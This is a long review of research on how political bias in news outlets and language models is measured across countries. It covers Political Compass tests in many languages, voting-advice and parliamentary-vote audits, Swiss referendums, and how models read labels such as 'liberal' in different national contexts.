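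This does not contradict the 3.11% figure from the United States, which concerns the direction of an article's leaning rather than how partisan it is. Some of the American outlets are also strongly partisan, while the Dutch papers were all fairly close to the middle and had professional editors. An outlet's rating is most informative where outlets differ sharply, so a method that works on American news may work poorly in a country with a less divided press.

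### A French scale from French evidence

Sobhy (2026), in *FrIdéo*, rated 30 French news outlets without taking the American centre as a starting point. He combined nine kinds of evidence, including who owns an outlet, how audiences perceive it, which sites link to it, which politicians it invites and what words it uses. Each kind of evidence is first put on a common scale. For an outlet with n kinds of evidence, the next step is

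position = α × average of the evidence + (1 − α) × historical tradition, with α = n / (n + 2)

An outlet's founding tradition makes up half of its score if it has only two kinds of evidence, and a fifth if it has eight. Zero on the final scale is the average of the 30 outlets. The communist *L'Humanité* is furthest left, at −2.41, and *Valeurs actuelles* is furthest right, at +1.87. The scores cannot be compared with those of another country's press, and adding more French outlets would shift them.

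One of the nine kinds of evidence is MBFC's rating, so Sobhy also calculated the scores without it. These scores put the 15 outlets that MBFC covers in nearly the same order as MBFC did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The American ratings therefore do not seem to have reversed left and right in France. The categories agreed less well. On a seven-step scale from far left to far right, six outlets received the same label and eight were one step apart. The investigative website Mediapart differed by more than one step, as MBFC called it left-centre and the French evidence put it on the far left.

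An analyst can probably use either source to find out which of two French papers is further left, but counts of "left" and "centre" outlets will differ between the sources. This disagreement does not prove that MBFC's category boundaries are wrong for France, because Sobhy chose his own. Half of the French outlets also have no MBFC rating to compare.

A single scale also merges different reasons for being on the right. *La Croix* is right of centre because of its Catholic tradition, and the business daily *Les Echos* because of its economic liberalism. Sobhy found little evidence that a second axis would separate the outlets better, but he tested this with only four kinds of evidence. Economic liberalism counts towards the right on this scale, as it does in the scheme with eight policies.

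Ratings can also go out of date. In June 2023, a former editor of *Valeurs actuelles* became editorial director of the *Journal du Dimanche*. Sobhy tracked the paper's use of politically loaded phrases, such as "systemic racism" on the left and "mass immigration" on the right, ignoring those that writers put in quotation marks or otherwise distanced themselves from. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the paper moved from −0.16 before the change to +0.30 in the following six months and +0.57 in the first half of 2024. Training data that give all the paper's articles one label will mislabel either the older or the newer ones.

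### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to assign the labels because people cannot read millions of documents. In a second part of their study, before sorting documents by policy, Ceron and colleagues had two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, classify them as left, neutral or right. The instructions use American definitions, with left meaning a clear bias towards "Democratic/progressive viewpoints" and right a clear bias towards "Republican/conservative viewpoints". They also list phrases that signal each side, such as "death tax" for the right and "estate tax" for the left, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States.

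The same study therefore contains a European scheme, in which "liberal" can describe left-wing or right-wing positions, and an American one, in which it describes only left-wing positions. Suppose a chatbot advises the German government to cut taxes, loosen regulation and give same-sex couples more rights. Under the eight-policy scheme, a judge would record support for both a liberal economic policy and a liberal society. Under the American instructions, the judge must give a single verdict and may choose "neutral" as a compromise, even though the advice is a recognisable FDP position and not neutral.

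The two schemes agreed well in a test. When Ceron and colleagues converted the human policy labels into "left" and "right", the American-style judge identified 81% of the left documents and 89% of the right ones. But the test included only documents whose policy positions were all left (81 documents) or all right (64 documents). This excluded any document that supported both free markets and gay rights. The result therefore shows that the judge recognises consistently left or right documents, but not how it labels the combinations of positions that separate European liberals from American ones.

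Some of the documents were example answers for a chatbot to learn from, so the judge was in effect rating chatbot answers. It found 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow instructions. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 in the much larger collections from earlier stages of training. The policy scores also lean left, so the lean is unlikely to come from the judge's instructions alone. Its size is less certain, because a judge with a different idea of the centre would classify some documents as neutral that this one did not, and vice versa. For example, an answer that defends compulsory health insurance supports a social programme, which the judge's instructions list as left, but both of Germany's traditional main parties support such insurance.

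A judge's rating may also depend on a source's reputation. When Mujahid and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B only the names of news outlets, it reproduced MBFC's three-way rating in 87% of cases. In a smaller test, where it was given summaries of five articles from each outlet, it matched the rating 75% of the time. The model had evidently learned the outlets' reputations during training, and most of those reputations concern American politics. If a chatbot's answer names a newspaper, a judge may therefore rate the paper rather than the answer.

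Labels that a model produces can become training data for other programs. GPT-4 wrote both the political statements and their labels in two of the 12 datasets that Volf and Simko collected. No person chose the labels, so a classifier trained on these datasets learns to separate left from right as GPT-4 does. If a researcher uses that classifier to check an OpenAI chatbot, agreement between the two could simply mean that both learned the same American usage.

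## Political-compass tests given to language models

Researchers who want a political label for a chatbot itself, rather than for a text, often have it fill in a questionnaire written for people. A common choice is the Political Compass Test, a website that went online in 2001 and has kept largely the same statements since. It works as follows:

1. The respondent reads 62 statements: 7 about the country and the world, 14 about the economy, 18 about personal values, 12 about wider society, 5 about religion and 6 about sex.
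2. For each statement, the respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". There is no neutral answer.
3. The website converts each answer into points, using weights it does not publish, and adds them up separately for an economic and a social axis.
4. The respondent gets two scores between −10 and +10. Negative scores mean left and libertarian, and positive scores mean right and authoritarian.

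To test a language model, researchers usually send it each statement together with the four options. They then score the answers on the test's website or with a copy of its formula.

### How the answers become a score

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the test's hidden weights by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and recording the scores. They fitted a formula to 322 sets and used it to predict the scores of the other 50. The predictions were typically off by about 0.003 points on a 20-point scale, so the reconstruction is almost exact.

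Eighteen statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one, about restricting multinationals' monopolies, affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, but the social score by only 0.47. Together, the statements on each axis can therefore move its score by roughly 20 points (18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47), the full length of the axis.

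Levy Yeyati and colleagues use an older reconstruction, which makes it easier to see where the difference comes from:

economic score = economic points / 8 + 0.38

social score = social points / 19.5 + 2.41

Before the division, a statement is worth about 9 points on either axis. After it, each economic statement counts for more, because fewer of them cover the same range. If a model misreads an economic statement, or a translator changes its meaning, the error distorts the result more than twice as much as an error in a social statement would.

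A respondent who picks answers at random will on average land at the centre, so a small model can look centrist even if its answers show no sign of any position. Debevc and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model they tested, gave answers on the left or libertarian side half of the time, the share expected from random answering. The much larger 27B version did so about 70% of the time.

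A habit of agreeing or disagreeing does not affect the economic score, because agreement is the left-wing answer to nine economic statements and the right-wing answer to the other nine. The social statements split 12 to 31, so the habit does shift the social score. Their wording indicates that agreement is usually the authoritarian answer, as with "An eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth". Someone who strongly disagrees with everything should therefore get an economic score of 0 and a clearly libertarian social score. Debevc and colleagues instead place that respondent 4.36 points from the centre on the authoritarian side, which looks like a sign error.

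### Which country's politics the statements describe

Whoever writes a political questionnaire has to decide which disputes to include. The Political Compass test covers marijuana, spanking, religious values in schools, public broadcasting, abstract art and astrology. It has one statement on whether immigrants can integrate, but none on how many immigrants a country should admit, on gun control or on the European Union.

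The test omits some countries' main political divisions. It has no statement on North Korea, which divides South Koreans, or on Japan's pacifist constitution. Two Taiwanese people who disagree completely about unification with China could end up at the same point on the compass. The test also has no statement on corruption, so it misses much of the disagreement about elites that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

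The scoring also fixes which answer counts as left. Agreeing with "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade" moves the economic score to the left. This fits Costa Rica in 2008, where opponents of free trade tended to place themselves further left. In Jamaica and Guyana that year, supporters of free trade leaned left, so the usual scoring would have been backwards. The scoring also fits the United States less well now that Donald Trump has made tariffs a central Republican policy, so a Trump voter who strongly agrees because he likes the tariffs gets a more left-wing score.

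Another statement credits one-party states with avoiding the arguments that slow progress in a democracy. The test scores agreement as authoritarian, which is reasonable anywhere, but the party politics associated with that view vary by country. In Germany, agreeing would put someone outside the democratic mainstream. In Taiwan, it might remind an older voter of the Kuomintang's decades of martial law, when the ruling party was on the anti-communist right. In mainland China, agreeing means defending the existing system, which is much of what being on the "left" means there. A Chinese scorer could reasonably count the answer on the left-right axis, but the website counts it only on the social one.

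The test's zero point is also a choice. One statement is that people who can pay should have access to better medical care, and agreeing counts as right-wing. Germany lets high-income employees leave public health insurance for private insurance, and governments led by both main parties have kept this arrangement, so a German who agrees may just be content with the current system. Canadian provinces restrict private payment for services that public insurance covers, so agreeing there is a more serious challenge to a popular institution. The test moves both respondents the same distance to the right, although the Canadian is probably further from the centre of national opinion.

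Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that a score of (0, 0) is the average for any public today. They add that the passage of time can have the same effect as a difference in country, since some disputes from 2001 have faded and newer ones are missing from the test.

Feng, Park and colleagues gave the political compass test to 14 models in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) and warned that it concentrates on the issues and debates of the Western world. Most later criticism, however, was about whether a model's answers were stable enough to score.

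### Forced answers and changed wording

By February 2024, 12 papers had used the Political Compass Test on language models, and all had tested some version of GPT-3.5. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed these papers in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* and found that ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four options. They then tested ten models without such prompts. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one only 76% of the time. In a sample of the unusable answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides.

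More forceful prompts, such as an instruction to choose "or I will lose my job", produced more usable answers from some models. GPT-4 still gave almost none, and the Llama 2 models followed simple instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Many newer models answer nearly every statement when asked to choose.

Small changes in wording also moved the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −3.2 on the economic axis and −4.4 on the social axis when asked to "state" its opinion of each statement, but −1.5 and −1.9 when asked how it "perceives" the statement. Röttger and colleagues point out that this gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's own chart for the 2020 election. The comparison also shows how close together the test places the two sides of the main division in American politics.

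In another experiment, Röttger and colleagues asked two models to express an opinion in a blog post, podcast or similar format. GPT-3.5 changed from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any statement. On the social axis, 85% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69% of Mistral's were towards the libertarian side. Disagreement counts as libertarian on most social statements, so some of the apparent change in politics may be a general tendency to disagree when writing at length.

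### The test in other languages

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) made the largest comparison across languages in *Navigating the Political Compass*. They used Google Translate to translate the test into the 33 official languages of the 50 most populous countries, and gave it to 15 models. They first checked whether a model could handle a language by having it translate an English sentence into that language and back. They asked each question up to five times and used the most common answer. Mistral 7B completed the test in only 14 languages, and the best models completed it in 28.

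Helwe and colleagues calculated each model's average position across languages, then measured how far its position in each language was from that average. The average distance was 3.15 points, compared with 1.24 when they kept the prompt in English and assigned the model a nationality. Changing the language typically moved a model by more than the 2.3 points between the centre and the average position of all the models (−1.24 on the economic axis and −1.93 on the social one).

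Some of that movement has nothing to do with politics. In Thai, all 15 models answered "strongly disagree" to every statement, including statements that contradict each other. The reconstructed formula would give each model an economic score of 0 and a libertarian score of about −4.4. Helwe and colleagues suspect a translation problem. If they are right, one badly translated set of answer options could make all 15 models appear to have the same ideology.

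In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models in 14 languages, using the official translations of the Political Compass Test. They worded the question around each statement in 11 ways, which gave 11 results per model and language. English scores were among the most left-wing and libertarian, while scores in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were often closer to the centre or on the other side of it.

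Gurgurov and colleagues compared models' scores across 14 languages, testing each of the 91 language pairs for a significant difference. Qwen-3-8B's economic scores differed significantly in 13 pairs and its social scores in 16. For Aya-Expanse-32B, a larger model built for many languages, economic scores differed in 44 pairs and social scores in 53. The researchers suggest that larger models learn to represent ideology with finer differences between languages.

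Larger models may also answer more consistently across prompts, which would make even small differences between languages statistically significant. Aya-Expanse-32B fits this explanation, because it has the most language pairs with significant differences even though nearly all its languages cluster tightly on the chart.

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reused the 50-country benchmark. It reports one score per language, averaged over all 62 statements, for what appears to be a DeepSeek model. The scale runs from −10 to +10, and negative scores mean left or libertarian. Scores ranged from −2.49 in Portuguese to +2.62 in Zulu, and for 18 of the 32 languages the margin of error included zero. The only clearly positive scores were in Thai and five African languages (Amharic, Northern Sotho, Tsonga, Xhosa and Zulu). A small model has probably seen little text in most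 of these languages, so weak understanding could explain the pattern just as well as politics could.

A single combined score also does not show which axis produced it. Nadeem and colleagues describe the English answers as slightly conservative, particularly on the economy, and the German ones as progressive. Yet the combined score is further to the left or libertarian side in English (−1.10) than in German (−0.71). Nadeem and colleagues also say that humans translated the statements, but Helwe and colleagues, who created the benchmark, report using Google Translate.

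The effect of language looks smaller when researchers average out other influences. Debevc and colleagues gave the test to eight models in 14 languages, testing each model version with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order. Language typically shifted a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The 3.15 points in the 33-language study combine both axes and include languages that some models handle very poorly, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the smaller shift suggests that a good part of the larger figure comes from translation, prompt format and poor comprehension.

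### Model rankings that reverse

A shift of half a point can change the order of models, because many are closer together than that. In the English results of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the average economic distance between two models was 0.575 points, about half the change caused by reversing a single economic answer. The table gives the models' economic scores, with lower numbers further left.

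| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Mistral Large is the furthest right of the five models in English and the furthest left in Spanish. The three OpenAI models score almost the same in English, but in French they shift more than six points to the left over three generations. A researcher who tested them only in English would conclude that their position had not changed.

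The five models form ten pairs. On the economic axis, four pairs change order when the test is in Spanish instead of English, and four do so in French. On the social axis, four change order in Spanish and five in French. Some of these reversals mean little. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, are only 0.06 points apart on the English social axis and could easily swap places in a repeat test. Others are more reliable, because they remained when independent machine translations replaced the official ones. Three economic and three social reversals remained in Spanish, and three economic and four social reversals remained in French.

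Five of the 18 economic statements produced 57% of the total economic change between English and Spanish, counting changes in both directions. Mistranslation is not the main cause of the shifts. Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked all 62 statements for differences in meaning and flagged ten, but leaving these out did not change the direction of any robust shift.

Results also depend on the wording within a language. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the questionnaires by machine-translating them into German and back, GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift to the right in Spanish disappeared, and the other four models scored further left in Spanish than in English. Results on another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, also varied by language, but the differences were not the same. These findings therefore do not show that Spanish makes models more left-wing in general. The size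 of the language effect also depends on the kind of statement, since Weeber and colleagues found very little effect with statements from voting advice applications.

### Staying in the same quadrant

All of these experiments vary the model, the language or the wording, but they score answers with the same weights and the same zero point in every language. They are good evidence that a score depends on how researchers ask the questions. Because the scoring stays fixed, they don't test whether the axes mean the same thing in Turkey as in Britain.

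Testing the axes would require human respondents. Researchers could give the questionnaire to a representative sample in each country and check whether people with otherwise similar economic views respond to the protectionism statement the same way across countries. If they don't, the statement has differential item functioning. The same survey would show where each country's average voter falls on the axes. It would have to compare countries and not just languages, since the same Spanish version can be used in Spain, Mexico and Argentina. Debevc and colleagues recommend comparing several countries that share a language for a similar reason.

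Defenders of the test can reply that the broad result hardly changes. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that all 15 combinations of model and language were on the economic left, and all were libertarian except GPT-3.5 in French, which was slightly authoritarian. The two models that Röttger and colleagues tested with different wordings stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant throughout. The test seems fairly dependable for these models if it is used only to determine which side of zero they are on.

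The reply works best for models far from the centre. If the average voter in some country would score −3 on the economic axis, a model at −2 is to the left of the website's centre but to the right of that voter, while a model at −6 is to the left of both. For −6 to be the centre of national opinion, the average voter would have to be 80% of the way from the right end of the axis to the left end, which seems unlikely in most countries. So the recent models in the table would probably count as economically left in most places, at least on the issues the test includes.

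A single quadrant label fits the smaller models less well. Gurgurov and colleagues found Aya-Expanse-8B spread over several quadrants, with Turkish firmly in the authoritarian right. In the 33-language study, 14 of the 15 models had a libertarian-left average, but a model's average can fall in that quadrant even when many of its individual languages don't. GPT-4o averaged −2.99 on the economic axis and −3.41 on the social one. Its results in individual languages were typically 3.41 points from that average, which is far enough to reach either axis if the shift is directly towards it.

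A model that always lands in the libertarian-left quadrant can still align with different political groups in different countries. In the United States, liberal Democrats typically support both redistribution and civil liberties. Pan and Xu found that Chinese people who favour civil liberties also tend to favour markets, so a chatbot in this quadrant would agree with the Chinese left about state intervention in the economy and with the Chinese right about personal freedom. In much of the world, economic and social views are only weakly correlated.

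## Audits built on a country's own parties and votes

Instead of placing a chatbot on a general scale, an auditor can compare its answers with the positions of real parties. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application from the Federal Agency for Civic Education, suits this purpose because the parties state officially whether they agree, disagree or are neutral on each of its statements. The auditor gives the model the same statements. An identical answer earns two points, an answer one step away earns one, and an opposite answer earns none:

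match = points / (2 × number of statements)

Suppose a model's answers favour a higher minimum wage, are neutral on a motorway speed limit and oppose new nuclear plants. A party that supports the wage increase and the speed limit and opposes the plants gets 5 of 6 points, or 83%. A party with the opposite positions gets 17%. This scoring doesn't require anyone to decide which answers are "left" or "liberal". The percentages still need a baseline, because a model that answered "neutral" to everything would match any party with clear positions at 50%.

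### Motions in three parliaments

Voting advice applications contain only a few dozen statements, but a parliament votes on hundreds of motions a year. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones, with the votes of 15, 9 and 10 parties respectively. They showed the models only each motion's request, because the introduction often argues for it. The models had to answer "for" or "against", and could also abstain on the Spanish motions. This method avoids having researchers pick the questions, although politicians still choose what comes to a vote.

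In all three countries, the models agreed most with parties on the left and least with those on the right, such as the Dutch PVV, the Norwegian Progress Party and Spain's Vox. Two models built for Norwegian and Spanish followed the same pattern. Most of the models were small, and the best known were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

Agreement rates can also reflect a model's tendency to vote yes. A model that voted for every motion would agree with each party as often as that party voted in favour. If an opposition party supported 70% of motions and a governing party 40%, the model would seem much closer to the opposition without having any political leaning.

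Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map with the parties, using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. One axis is economic. The other is social and runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The method has three steps:

1. Record each party's votes as numbers, with +1 for and −1 against, and look up its two expert scores.
2. Find weights for the motions that turn the parties' votes into their expert scores.
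3. Apply the same weights to the model's votes.

For each axis, this amounts to

position = constant + w₁ × vote₁ + w₂ × vote₂ + ...

With 15 parties and 2,701 motions, countless sets of weights would fit the expert scores perfectly. They used partial least squares, which avoids this by combining the motions into a few patterns that vary together with the scores. To check the result, they left out one party at a time and predicted its position from the others. This recovered between 81% and 97% of the variation.

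That is a good result for parties, but models may not vote like parties. If a model answered at random, its errors would largely cancel out over thousands of motions, and it would land near the same point each time. Several models answering at random could therefore form a tight cluster that looks like a shared ideology. The models here did cluster tightly, and several of the small ones gave uncertain answers.

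The map and the agreement rates also give different impressions of the Dutch results. On the map's social axis, D66 and the green-left alliance score about 1 to 2, while the models score about 5 to 6, close to the Christian Democrats. Chen and colleagues still describe the models' social values overall as liberal and progressive, which fits the agreement rates better than the Dutch map.

In a further experiment, the prompts attributed each motion to every party in turn. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became less likely to support motions attributed to right-wing parties. Of the two Dutch liberal parties, D66's name tended to raise support somewhat, particularly in Llama 2, while the VVD's name lowered it in most models. An audit with a single category for liberals would have averaged these effects and might have found no effect.

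### A questionnaire and a ballot in Switzerland

Even within one country, a model's apparent politics can depend on what it is asked to decide. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models were left of the parliamentary average, closest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte ("The Centre"). On the main axis, the models differed less from one another than politicians do within four of the six major parties. Chinese and Western models gave similar results.

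Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, using the summary from the government's information booklet. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, so the table compares the other eight models' average results on the two tests.

| Measure | Questionnaire | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a party's position from left to right and the models' agreement with it | −0.77 | +0.34 |
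| Agreement with the Social Democrats minus agreement with Die Mitte | +4 points | −22 points |

On the referendums, most models had the highest agreement with Die Mitte and the FDP, Switzerland's centre-right liberal party. The size of the change between the questionnaire and the referendums is hard to interpret because the two tests score answers differently. If a model answers "rather yes" and a party answers "rather no", the questionnaire still counts this as 75% agreement, while a yes against a no on a referendum counts as zero. But the difference in scoring cannot easily explain why the order of the parties changed.

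Barmettler suggests that models approve of progressive principles but become more cautious when a proposal has concrete costs. Grok and Mistral fit this well. They voted yes on only 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals, and both rejected progressive and conservative changes at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend yes more often, so a model that nearly always votes no will rarely agree with them. But the other six models voted yes 45% to 65% of the time, so a general dislike of change doesn't explain their results. The questionnaire also included a concrete proposal, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the models received arguments for and against it.

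Memory is another possible explanation. GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums, many of which it could have read about in training. Barmettler argues that remembering outcomes would not determine which party a model agrees with, but it could if centrist parties are usually on the winning side.

A check on referendums held after each model's release found no significant drop in how often the model matched the outcome, but the samples were tiny. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, matched 62.5% of the eight votes held after its release, compared with 75% of the earlier ones.

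Some models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the referendums, while Mistral did so on 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

### The Wahl-O-Mat: a model's answers and its advice

German audits mostly agree with the Swiss questionnaire. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT and two DeepSeek models on the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election. According to Barmettler, the models matched left-wing parties at more than 75%. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models leaned further left and that the language of the statements also affected the results.

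A chatbot may lean differently when it helps people choose a party than when it answers political questions itself. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, compared a model's advice to German voters with the recommendations of a standard formula that matches voters to parties on the issues they care about. The model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the Left Party or the BSW. Following the advice would still have led most voters to a party closer to their views, especially those with little education or interest in politics.

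The BSW combines left-wing economic policy with restrictive views on immigration. A model that links economic and social views might match the AfD to a voter who holds both positions. This is only a guess, and Atkinson and Saproza stress that the biases are very hard to trace.

Chatbots can also give bad voting advice because they get the parties' positions wrong. Researchers at TU Dortmund (2025) found that the election chatbot wahl.chat deviated from the parties' Wahl-O-Mat positions in a quarter of cases, and wahlweise.info in half. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, therefore uses Wahl-O-Mat data to measure whether models state the parties' positions correctly, which is separate from whether the models' own answers match those positions.

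### The same statements in five languages

Compass-test scores often change with the language, but Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found few such changes with 239 statements from European voting advice applications. They tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. Overall, the models' answers in the other four languages did not differ significantly from their answers in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

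Weeber and colleagues then trained two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos, rewarding left-wing answers in one and right-wing answers in the other. The models' opinions shifted in all five languages, not just English, so these models probably don't have a separate set of opinions for each language. A company that adjusts a chatbot's politics for American users may also change its answers in German and Italian.

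The result may not extend beyond Western languages. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, asked four models to write about 60 issues concerning the United States and China. On Chinese issues, 6% of GPT-4o mini's texts in English were entirely favourable, compared with 22% in Chinese. For DeepSeek-V3, the shares were 11% and 30%. The choice of issues may matter as much as the choice of languages, because governments disagree over Taiwan and Tibet in a way that they do not over a minimum wage.

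### Putting the parties in order

The questionnaires and motions from Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain all show models closer to the left than to the right. Local politicians or editors wrote the questions, and local parties supplied the answers for comparison, so the lean is not just a result of the American meaning of "liberal". However, the Swiss referendums show that it may not hold for every kind of question.

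Researchers bring the left-right label back when they summarise their results. "The model agrees with the Dutch Socialist Party on most motions" has a definite meaning, but "the model leans left" depends on how someone ordered the parties. Chen and colleagues list DENK, a Dutch party with strong support among voters of migrant background, among the left-progressive parties when they report agreement, but their map shows it as moderate or mildly traditional on social questions. Weeber and colleagues use the same eight policies as Ceron and colleagues, with "liberal" policies on both the left and the right, so a model with the views of a typical FDP voter could come out near the centre.

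Choosing one politician to represent each side causes a similar problem. In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, Ricciuti (2025) had four models choose between a "left" and a "right" candidate in ten countries, 100 times each. The models mostly chose the left, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked Giorgia Meloni in Italy 70 times and her opponent 21 times. But the right-wing candidate was a mainstream conservative in Germany and a far-right politician in Spain, France and Sweden. A model that merely avoided the far right would look left-wing in those three countries.

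Party texts offer a way to compare parties without asking a model for its opinion. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict what each party writes or says:

bits per character = −log₂ P(text) / number of characters

A lower figure means that the text is more predictable to the model. The researchers ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages, giving 4 points to the most predictable and 0 to the least. For the largest model they tested, before instruction tuning, social democrats averaged 3.3, conservatives 2.4, the socialist and other left 2.1, liberals 1.8 and nationalists 0.4. Conservatives came second, so the scores do not fall steadily from left to right, a pattern that a single left-right score would have hidden. Predictability does not establish agreement, because a model may have been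 trained on more text that resembles the manifestos of established parties.

The European audits also leave out the countries where the label "left" is most likely to mislead. In Slovakia or Bulgaria, a model that favoured both redistribution and gay rights might agree with one party on redistribution and another on gay rights. Comparing the model's answers with parliamentary votes from either country would show whether "left" is still a useful summary of its positions there.

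### India and South Korea

Audits outside Europe are fewer and use less comparable methods. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or politician named, and asked which sentence was more plausible. For American parties, the models linked positive descriptions to Democrats 600 times and to Republicans 48 times. They linked negative descriptions to Democrats 43 times and to Republicans 580 times.

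India showed no such division. The governing BJP, a Hindu nationalist party, received both the most positive and the most negative associations, perhaps because it appears more often in the models' training data than any other Indian party. Among BJP politicians, associations with Narendra Modi were fairly balanced, while those with the former prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee were mostly favourable. All the prompts were in English, so the experiment does not show what an Indian user would see in Hindi or Tamil. It also measures only associations with names, and a model could produce negative associations with a party's name while giving answers that match the party's policies.

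Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, created 5,000 simulated South Korean voters who matched the census and used survey data to label each one progressive, moderate or conservative. A model then read each profile in Korean and cast a vote. In the first version, 97% of the moderates voted for progressive candidates, which would have made a conservative victory almost impossible, although South Korea elected a conservative president in 2022.

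Kang rewrote the prompt to describe moderates as people who had voted for both sides and were about equally likely to choose either. The progressive share of their votes then averaged 59% across five elections and two models, but ranged from 28% to 95%. The improvement is partly a result of the new wording, which specifies roughly how moderates should divide.

A comparison with a much simpler prompt, which gave the voter's age, region and other characteristics but no political label, suggests that besides leaning progressive, the models had difficulty producing different votes for similar voters, whichever side the models favoured. The people Kang had classed as moderates voted progressive 82% of the time on average. The figure was between 70% and 100% in nine of the ten tests, but only 2% in the tenth, which tested the Chinese model Qwen3 on the 2024 parliamentary election.

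Two models also erred in opposite directions on the 2025 presidential election. Qwen3 gave the progressive Lee Jae-myung 61.3% of the vote, and EXAONE, a Korean model, gave him 41.6%. Lee actually won 49.4%, but the simulation left out a third candidate who won 8.3%. Lee's share of the votes cast for the two main candidates was about 54.5%, so Qwen3 was about 7 points too high and EXAONE about 13 too low. A claim that language models lean progressive in South Korea would be wrong for EXAONE in that election.

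The simulation also makes assumptions about what the Korean labels mean. On scales from 0 to 1, Kang set the average progressive and the average conservative 0.53 apart on social views and 0.44 apart on the economy, but only 0.30 apart on reunification with North Korea. These gaps resemble the American divide more than the Korean one, in which North Korea matters more. The simulated profiles could therefore understate the disagreement between Korean voters who differ mainly over North Korea.

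## Whether language models read ideological labels by national context

Label resolution means reading an ideological label in the sense it has in the country concerned. Given "a liberal voter in Germany", a model that does this will probably describe someone who wants lower taxes, while a model that doesn't will describe someone with the views of an American Democrat. Kang's simulated South Korean elections depended on how well the models understood "progressive" and "conservative", because most of the voter profiles contained one of these words or "moderate".

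Label resolution differs from both placing parties on the political spectrum and guessing which country a prompt concerns. A model may place Germany's FDP correctly on a left-right scale and still give "a German liberal" the opinions of an American Democrat, because it does not connect the word with the party. A model may also interpret "liberal" correctly when the prompt mentions Germany, but use the American sense when the prompt is in German and names no country.

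"A liberal voter" would test a model differently in each of these four countries:

| Country | Whom a liberal voter probably supports | What an American reading would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Democrats | Nothing |
| Germany | The FDP, if the word has its economic sense | Taxes, regulation and welfare |
| Australia | The Liberal Party, if the word refers to the party | Which side the voter is on |
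| Japan | A party of the moderate left | The main issues, which are the constitution and the US alliance |

Japan is the hardest case to score. A model that reads "liberal" in the American sense still puts the voter on the correct side, so a researcher who checks only for "left of centre" would miss the mistake. In Australia, a capital letter can distinguish a Liberal Party supporter from a "small-l liberal", but only in writing and not at the start of a sentence.

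### Placing parties by name

Language models can place European parties on a left-right scale fairly accurately. In *Mapping (A)Ideology* (2025), Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the names and countries of two parties and asked which was more right-wing in a given year. They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley-Terry method, which Hopkins and Noel also used for American senators. Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated this with three newer models in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026). They used all 347,801 pairs of parties from nine European Parliament election years between 1979 and 2019, with 112 to 362 parties each year.

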